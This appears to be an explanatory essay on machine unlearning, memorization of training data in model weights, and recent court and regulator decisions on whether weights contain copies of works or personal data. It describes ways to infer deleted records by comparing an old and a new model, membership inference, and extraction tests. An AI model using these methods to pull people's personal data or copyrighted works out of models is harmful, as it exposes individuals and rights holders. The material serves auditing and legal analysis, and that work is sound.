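Separate counts of colours and shapes provide 30 numbers. With 30 numbers and 256 possible deletions, ρ must be at least 17%. In the experiment, ρ was 77.5% for separate counts and 0.4% for counts of whole pairs. By a related theorem, for a fixed ρ between 0 and one half, the number of measurements must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of n.

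Deletions that remove only some of the requested records are harder to detect. In a test with 16 records, the best possible score of this kind gave unrelated deletions at most 14% of the score of a complete deletion. That maximum rose to 43% when the comparison included deletions of only one of two requested records. For requests covering three records, deleting only two could score 59%. An auditor who compares a claimed deletion only with models that kept everything could easily mistake a partial deletion for a complete one. The same mistake is likely with a much-copied book if the developer removes most, but not all, of the copies.

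Luo's team also used the colour task to evaluate 20 configurations, including the original model and retraining. They counted a deletion as successful if the test detected it at least 90% of the time and gave false alarms at most 5% of the time for every other pair. Retraining succeeded for every pair. The best approximate method succeeded for 98% of pairs in the 16-pair task, 29% with 64 pairs and 17% with 256. Gradient ascent and NPO, without a term to protect other data, removed the requested pair but distorted the rest so much that they succeeded for none. Longer runs did better, and five of 28 configurations succeeded for all 256 pairs after 800 updates. The task is far simpler than language, so these percentages are weak evidence about language models, but they show that success on a few chosen requests does not guarantee success on the rest.

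### What the old model gives away

Exact unlearning can expose the deleted record if someone has kept the old model. For example, the average of 2, 4 and 9 is 5, and after 9 is deleted it is 3. Someone who knows only how many values there were can't recover the deleted value from either average alone, but can from both, because 3 × 5 − 2 × 3 = 9. For a linear model, the change in the weights is H⁻¹g, and g is a multiple of the deleted example, so an observer who knows H can recover the example up to scale.

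Language models are much harder to compare in this way, because retraining with a different random seed changes all the weights. But having both models still helps with membership inference. The main difficulty there is estimating how many bits a passage would take if the model had never trained on it, and the new model provides an estimate. If a medical note takes 60 bits under the old model and 110 under the new one, while similar notes take about the same number under both, the note was probably in the forget set. Luo's counts of colours and shapes could also reveal what was deleted, although the paper treats detection only as a way to check a deletion. In that task, 1,020 outputs from the new model would narrow the 256 pairs to about six candidates on average, because four or five other pairs would also be missing by chance. With 3,000 outputs, the deleted pair would almost certainly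 be the only one missing.

The procedure therefore has to include deleting the old model from the company's servers. For an open-weight model, removing every copy may be impossible, since people who have already downloaded it can keep it. Differential privacy reduces the risk. If both models come from independent training runs, each with a pure differential privacy guarantee of ε, and the second was trained without the deleted record, the pair can reveal at most 1.44ε bits about the record's contents. This limit doesn't cover the fact that someone requested a deletion.

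### Low averages and guarantees for every record

A model's small size does not guarantee that it stores little about any particular training sequence, because training can use the available capacity very unevenly. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 can hold an average of only about 2 bits for each 1,024 tokens of its training text. Pure differential privacy with an ε of 2 would allow 2.9 bits, but that limit would apply to every sequence, whereas the 2 bits are an average over nearly 15 billion sequences. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model can hold an average of about 17 bits per sequence, yet it can reproduce 1,024-token passages of *Harry Potter* that would take about 3,000 bits to encode without memorization.

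Reducing what the weights store would lower the risk of extraction, but it can make certified deletion from the weights alone harder. The threshold learner holds only 10 bits about its training set, 990 too few to support the deletions, so the developer must also keep the remaining data or a detailed summary of it. Those records need protection too, and a later deletion request will apply to them as well as to the model.

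## What courts and regulators have said about data in weights

Anyone who asks a company to delete a song or a medical record from its model assumes that the model contains it, which AI companies often deny in court. Judges then face a factual question and a legal one, and answering one does not settle the other. The factual question is how much information about the song or record the weights hold and what it takes to extract it. The legal question is whether weights that hold this information are a "copy" of the work or contain "personal data".

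Most copyright suits against AI companies concern the copies that developers make for training, or the models' outputs. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, write that courts paid little attention to the model itself until November 2025, when judges in London and Munich reached opposite conclusions a week apart. The main decisions so far are these:

| Case | Material | Conclusion | Latest reported status |
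|---|---|---|---|
| Getty Images v Stability AI, High Court, London, 4 November 2025 | Photographs | The model is not an infringing copy | Permission to appeal, December 2025 |
| GEMA v OpenAI, Munich Regional Court, 11 November 2025 | Song lyrics | Memorized lyrics in the weights are reproductions | Under appeal, August 2026 |
| GEMA v Suno, Munich Regional Court, 31 July 2026 | Musical compositions | Memorized music in the weights is a reproduction | Not final, September 2026 |
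| Like Company v Google, EU Court of Justice | News articles | The Court's adviser recommends not answering the questions about training | Adviser's opinion on 3 November 2026, judgment to follow |

### Lyrics and melodies in Munich

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers in Germany, sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT had output in response to simple questions. OpenAI argued that its models reflect what they learned from the training data as a whole and do not store particular texts. The court compared the outputs with the lyrics and concluded that the models had memorized them, because the matching texts were too long and complex to be a coincidence. As Okoń explains in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, the court held that this memorization was a reproduction under Article 2 of the EU's 2001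 copyright directive. OpenAI's appeal was still open on 19 August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

The court's inference works like an extraction test. A 300-word lyric takes about 1,200 bits to encode at 3 bits per token, a rate that already allows for general knowledge of the language. A question of a dozen tokens can carry about 200 bits at most. If the chatbot does not search the web while it answers, most of the lyric has to come from the weights. Famous lyrics also appear on many websites, and models memorize frequently repeated text most reliably.

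The case against Suno, a company whose model generates songs from short text prompts, was harder to prove. It concerned only the music of six compositions, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Suno accepted that recordings of all six were in its training data. According to Conventus Law's account of the judgment, GEMA's prompts included the lyrics, the title and a style, but nothing about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. GEMA entered each prompt between 4 and 176 times, and for every song it obtained an output that the court found recognizably similar to the original.

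Suno replied that its weights held only learned mathematical patterns and that GEMA's prompts had caused the resemblance. The court rejected both arguments. It reasoned that lyrics limit which syllables can fall on a stressed beat, but a composer could set the same words to entirely different music, so the melody must have come from the model. It also held that entering a prompt repeatedly does not steer the model, because the prompt, the weights and the resulting probabilities stay the same.

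The first point is sound, because a full set of lyrics carries a lot of information but little of it is about the tune. The second point needs a qualification, because repeated attempts make a chance match more likely even though the probability of each output stays the same. With one success in 176 attempts, repetition can account for about 7.5 bits of the match. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that a 30-note melody takes 120 bits to encode using a model trained on the style but not the song, and that listeners would recognize any of a million versions of it. The range of acceptable versions accounts for 20 bits and repetition for 7.5, so more than 90 bits must come from memory of the song. For a short or conventional phrase, these two factors might explain the whole match. A useful control would be to enter the lyrics of songs released after the model was trained, since any matches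 would show how often it produces a tune it wasn't trained on.

The court refused to appoint an expert because Suno had not addressed the memorization studies in evidence or offered another explanation for the outputs. Its finding therefore rests on the two sides' evidence and arguments, and nobody measured how much of the songs the weights held.

In the OpenAI case, the court had described the lyrics as completely incorporated into the model. In the Suno case, it required less, holding that a model memorizes a work when its parameters incorporate at least part of the content itself, beyond the patterns and correlations that models normally extract. This test resembles measuring memorization against a reference model, but the court set no minimum number of bits and looked instead at which part of the work the model had incorporated.

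Suno also argued that a reproduction needs a stable storage location that someone can address and read repeatedly. The court responded by comparing the weights to a progressively stored JPEG, which scatters its information, and to an MP3, which discards detail that listeners would not notice. Weights lose detail much less evenly than either format, but the comparison supports the narrower point that a scattered and lossy encoding can still be a copy.

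The judgment is not final. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reported on 7 September that the deadline for an appeal had not yet passed.

### Photographs in London

Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It still argued that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into the country. Getty read the statute as covering the model even if the weights stored no photographs, because making the model had involved copying them.

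The judge, Joanna Smith, agreed that an infringing copy can be intangible, such as a file of weights. But she held that it must have contained a copy of the work at some point, and that Stable Diffusion's weights never had. She described the weights as the product of patterns and features learned during training. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this issue.

The Freelance says the Suno judgment directly contradicts the Getty judgment. The outcomes conflict, but the two courts considered different models and different evidence. GEMA presented outputs that matched particular works. Getty's argument did not depend on stored photographs, so the judge did not have to decide whether anyone could recover a particular photograph.

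The statement that the weights store no training images is too strong as a general description of Stable Diffusion. For *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues took the captions of 350,000 heavily duplicated training images and used an early version of the model to generate 500 images from each caption. Among the 175 million outputs, they found near-exact copies of about 100 training images. This is good evidence that the weights stored some training images, but it also suggests that they stored very few, and it does not show that any of those were Getty's photographs.

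### Cases that have not reached the weights

As Lemley and Cooper point out, American courts have not yet decided whether a model is a copy of the works it has memorized. In Andersen v. Stability AI and Kadrey v. Meta, courts rejected the broader claim that a model is a derivative work of everything it was trained on. Both decisions are consistent with the technical finding that models retain almost nothing of most training texts, and with the Munich rulings, which concern only particular works.

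The evidence in such a case can depend on who sues. In Kadrey v. Meta, the tests extracted no more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book from Meta's Llama models. Cooper and colleagues likewise found hardly any of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* in Llama 3.1 70B, but nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel. A court that heard only about *Sandman Slim* could correctly find that the model had not memorized it, which could mislead readers into thinking the model had memorized no books.

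The Munich court applied American law to Suno's training, which took place in the United States, and rejected the fair use defence. Judges had accepted that defence in Kadrey v. Meta and Bartz v. Anthropic, but the Munich court considered those cases different because the training material had not reappeared in the outputs. It did not decide whether Suno's weights are a reproduction under American law.

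Like Company v Google is the first case about generative AI to reach the EU Court of Justice. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, alleges that Google trained its Gemini models on articles from its websites and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. A court in Budapest referred four questions, two about training and two about the answers. At the hearing, a judge asked whether Google acknowledged a risk of memorization. Google's lawyer replied that statistical systems cannot completely rule it out, but that there was no evidence of the model reproducing particular articles, according to Hong's report for Courthouse News.

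The Court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026, which is summarized in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He considers the training questions hypothetical, partly because there is no evidence that Google trained on Like Company's articles, and advises the Court not to answer them. For completeness, he adds that an EU copyright exception for text and data mining (automated analysis of texts and other data) generally permits training. The exception requires lawful access, so developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites (Cornelißen, *EuGH-Gutachten*, 2026). In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he cautions that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional, and none of his views bind the Court.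 If the Court follows his advice, it will decide the case on the chatbot's answers, and European law will still have no binding rule on whether memorization in weights is reproduction.

Those answers are weak evidence of what Gemini's weights store, because the chatbot can fetch web pages while it answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The text of a fetched article becomes part of the model's input, and the model can repeat that text whether or not it trained on it, as OLMo 2 did when researchers gave it passages to repeat. A test of the weights would have to switch retrieval off.

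Extraction and membership tests would probably not prove that Google trained on Like Company's articles, even if it did. Google's own records of its training data would be much better evidence.

### The argument from size

Suno argued that its weights could not hold even 1% of its training data, which may well be correct. The smallest Llama 3 model's weights could hold far less than 1% of its training data, and even the largest open models could not hold all of their training text. The size argument is therefore a good answer to the claim that a model contains its whole training set.

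GEMA had made no such claim. As the Munich court noted, GEMA's case concerned six works, and research links memorization to how often a work appears in the training data. Suno itself had described this mechanism for popular songs.

Suno's own figure also leaves ample room for six songs. The company trained on millions of complete recordings. If there were two million, 1% would be 20,000, and weights with room for only a hundredth as many could still hold 200. A composition also contains far less information than a recording, which includes the voices, instruments and production.

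The same calculation works for text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 can hold about 29 billion bits:

| Item | Approximate bits | How many would fill the model |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit number | 27 | 1.1 billion |
| 300-word song lyric | 1,200 | 24 million |
| 600-word news article | 2,400 | 12 million |

These figures assume that the weights hold nothing else, and the first row leaves out the space needed to link a number to a person. But they show why the size of the weights is almost useless as a defence against a claim about one item, and a low average over the training set does not help either.

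Claimants can also misuse the capacity calculation. A model with room for 12 million articles may not contain any particular one, so capacity is not evidence of copying. To show that a model stores a particular item, claimants need evidence about that item, such as an extraction test with a suitable control.

### Copies and patterns

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorized a work is legally a copy of it. American copyright law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which someone can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with the help of a machine. In their view, a storage device that holds the weights meets this definition for every work the model has memorized. Fair use or a licence may still permit that copy.

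Lemley and Cooper are less sure that the statute gives an answer. They find it and earlier cases largely unhelpful because courts have never had to decide whether something that might or might not output a work is a copy of it. They predict that judges will look at how the model functions and find a copy only if the work is straightforward to extract. They consider this result unsatisfying as policy but the most likely one under current law. A. Feder Cooper co-wrote both papers, and Lemley previously represented defendants in several AI copyright cases, including Kadrey v. Meta and Bartz v. Anthropic.

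Extraction research can provide numbers for such a test, but judges would have to choose the threshold. Llama 3.1 70B can produce most of a Harry Potter novel from its opening words, which is straightforward by any standard. An 800-token prompt extracts much more of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* than a 50-token one, but a user would need to own the book to supply such prompts. Some memorized passages of *The Da Vinci Code* would take more attempts to extract than anyone could make. The weights contain information from all three books, but a court that applied Lemley and Cooper's test might find that they contain a copy of only the Harry Potter novel.

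In the Suno case, the court rejected GEMA's claim that Suno made the songs available for users to access at a time of their choosing, because as many as 176 identical prompts might be needed to get a match. The court still found that Suno had communicated the songs to the public in two ways. Suno did so by offering the model, because the model holds the songs ready for retrieval, whether or not anyone retrieves them. It also did so through the outputs, because anyone can register, so even a match on every 176th attempt reaches a public. One in 176 is about 0.6%, several times the 0.1% at which Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted, although the court was judging musical resemblance and they require an exact match.

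Okoń reports that most German and international scholars treat memorization as reproduction. A minority, represented by Leistner and Antoine, disagree and hold that the weights don't contain works, because nobody can identify a specific work within the parameters. Memorized data is indeed hard to locate. Researchers have found memorized labels in neurons scattered over many layers, and memorized stories are hard to separate from a model's general language ability. But a work can be recoverable from a set of numbers even if no particular part of the set stores it. Arithmetic coding, for example, turns a whole text into one number that can be decoded back into the text, although no digit of that number corresponds to a single letter.

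Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the first Munich ruling stretches the meaning of "reproduction" by treating the mere possibility of reconstructing a work as enough, even though the model contains no physical copy. A test based on possibility alone would cover too much, since a user can get almost any text out of a language model with enough effort. The objection is weaker when a court first subtracts what the prompt, luck and general knowledge contribute, because whatever remains is information about that work in the weights. The Munich court tried to do this in the Suno case.

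The defence that weights hold "only statistical patterns" fails for similar reasons. "After these 50 tokens, this token follows with a probability of 99%" is a statistical pattern, but a long enough chain of such patterns can specify the full text of a novel. The defence is accurate for the great majority of training texts, which affect the weights mainly by improving predictions about language in general, but when a work is heavily memorized, the patterns include the work itself. Courts can still decide that such an encoding is not a "reproduction" in law, but they would have to base that decision on their interpretation of the statute, not on a claim that the weights lack the information.

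### Personal data

Copyright protects the way a work expresses something but leaves the facts free to use, a point Szpunar stresses for news articles. Data protection law covers information about an identifiable person, however it is worded. A model that has learned someone's date of birth from a hundred differently worded pages may therefore contain personal data without containing a copy of any page. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks stored details of millions of invented people in this way.

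In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that large language models store no personal data. It said a model contains only fragments of words and abstract mathematical relations between them, none of which refers to an individual. The authority still required developers to have a legal basis for using personal data in training. But in its view, people's rights to access, correct or erase their data apply to an AI system's inputs and outputs, not to the model.

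The probability that a model gives to a whole sequence after a name or a question identifies a person, even though the separate fragments don't, just as no single digit of a phone number refers to anyone. When Tan and colleagues put secret eight-digit numbers into an adapter's training data, the adapter typically had a one-in-six chance of producing a number it had been exposed to 48 times. Without training on that number, the chance would be one in 100 million. An adapter that makes a number 16 million times more probable stores information about it. The Hamburg thesis is therefore wrong as a statement about all language models, even if a particular model stores nothing usable about most people.

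The authority was right to warn that a plausible personal detail in a model's output may not have been memorized from the training data. Models often guess, and some guesses are correct. Testing the same question on a model that wasn't trained on the person's data would show how often a guess is correct.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different view in Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. It said authorities cannot treat every model trained on personal data as anonymous and must assess each case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. The assessment must cover all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The Board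 mentions membership inference and the reconstruction of training data among the possible attacks.

This test fits the technical evidence much better, because the answer can vary between models, between people and between kinds of access. It is also demanding, because a low average risk isn't enough when a few people may be far more exposed than the rest. After three exposures, a typical secret in Tan's experiment had only a one-in-4-million chance of coming out, which many people would call insignificant. But the adapter was still about 25 times as likely to produce the correct number as a random guess, and someone who had narrowed the possibilities to two or three could often use it to pick out the right one.

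A later judgment of the EU Court of Justice, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, supports a similar conclusion. The Court held in September 2025 that data with the names removed is not necessarily personal data for every recipient, because a recipient may have no realistic way to identify anyone. The case did not concern AI, but the same reasoning might make a language model's weights personal data for a company that can extract records from them and not for a customer who can't.

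### Preventing and removing storage

The legal classification affects what a company has to do. According to Conventus Law's *Landmark Ruling of the Munich Regional Court*, OpenAI might have to combine measures such as output filters, licences and retraining to prevent further infringements. A filter stops the lyrics from reaching users but leaves them in the weights, so it cannot cure the infringement if storage itself infringes, as the Munich court held. Under the test that Lemley and Cooper predict, a filter might be enough for a model that runs only on its owner's servers, because it makes extraction harder. It would not help with weights that anyone can download and run without the filter.

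The injunction against Suno goes further and prohibits the company from storing the works in its models, as well as from training on them and generating infringing outputs (Bristows, *GEMA v Suno*, 2026). Retraining without the six songs would be the most reliable way to comply, provided Suno also found and removed any cover versions and live recordings of them in its training data. If Suno used an unlearning method instead, GEMA's failure to extract the songs would not prove that they had been deleted.

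According to Conventus Law, the judgment leaves for the enforcement stage the question of whether the injunction covers versions of Suno's model later than v3.5 and v4, the two in the case. A new version trained from scratch on licensed music might not contain the songs, while one trained starting from the old weights could still contain them.

Requests to erase personal data raise a further difficulty, because they concern a person, while unlearning methods work on a list of training examples. If the company misses some of the web pages that mention someone's address, those pages still influence the model, even if the company perfectly deletes the rest.

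Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* describes how the court divided model development into two phases. The text and data mining exception covers the first, in which developers copy and convert works for analysis, but not the second, in which the model takes the works into its parameters. This line is less clear inside a network, because the same weight adjustments teach general patterns and store particular works, so a developer can't do one without the other. The distinction makes more sense when applied to what the finished weights contain.

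The court added that if current technology cannot prevent memorization, the exception does not cover training on protected works. If this condition is read strictly, few developers could meet it. Removing duplicates reduces memorization but misses near-copies. Differential privacy makes the model less capable and gives little protection to a work that appears in many sequences. The exception would then cover almost no training of large language models on protected works, whereas Szpunar believes that it generally permits such training. A narrower reading, which denied the exception only for works that a model has memorized, would be easier to reconcile with his opinion, but a developer can't know in advance exactly which works those will be.
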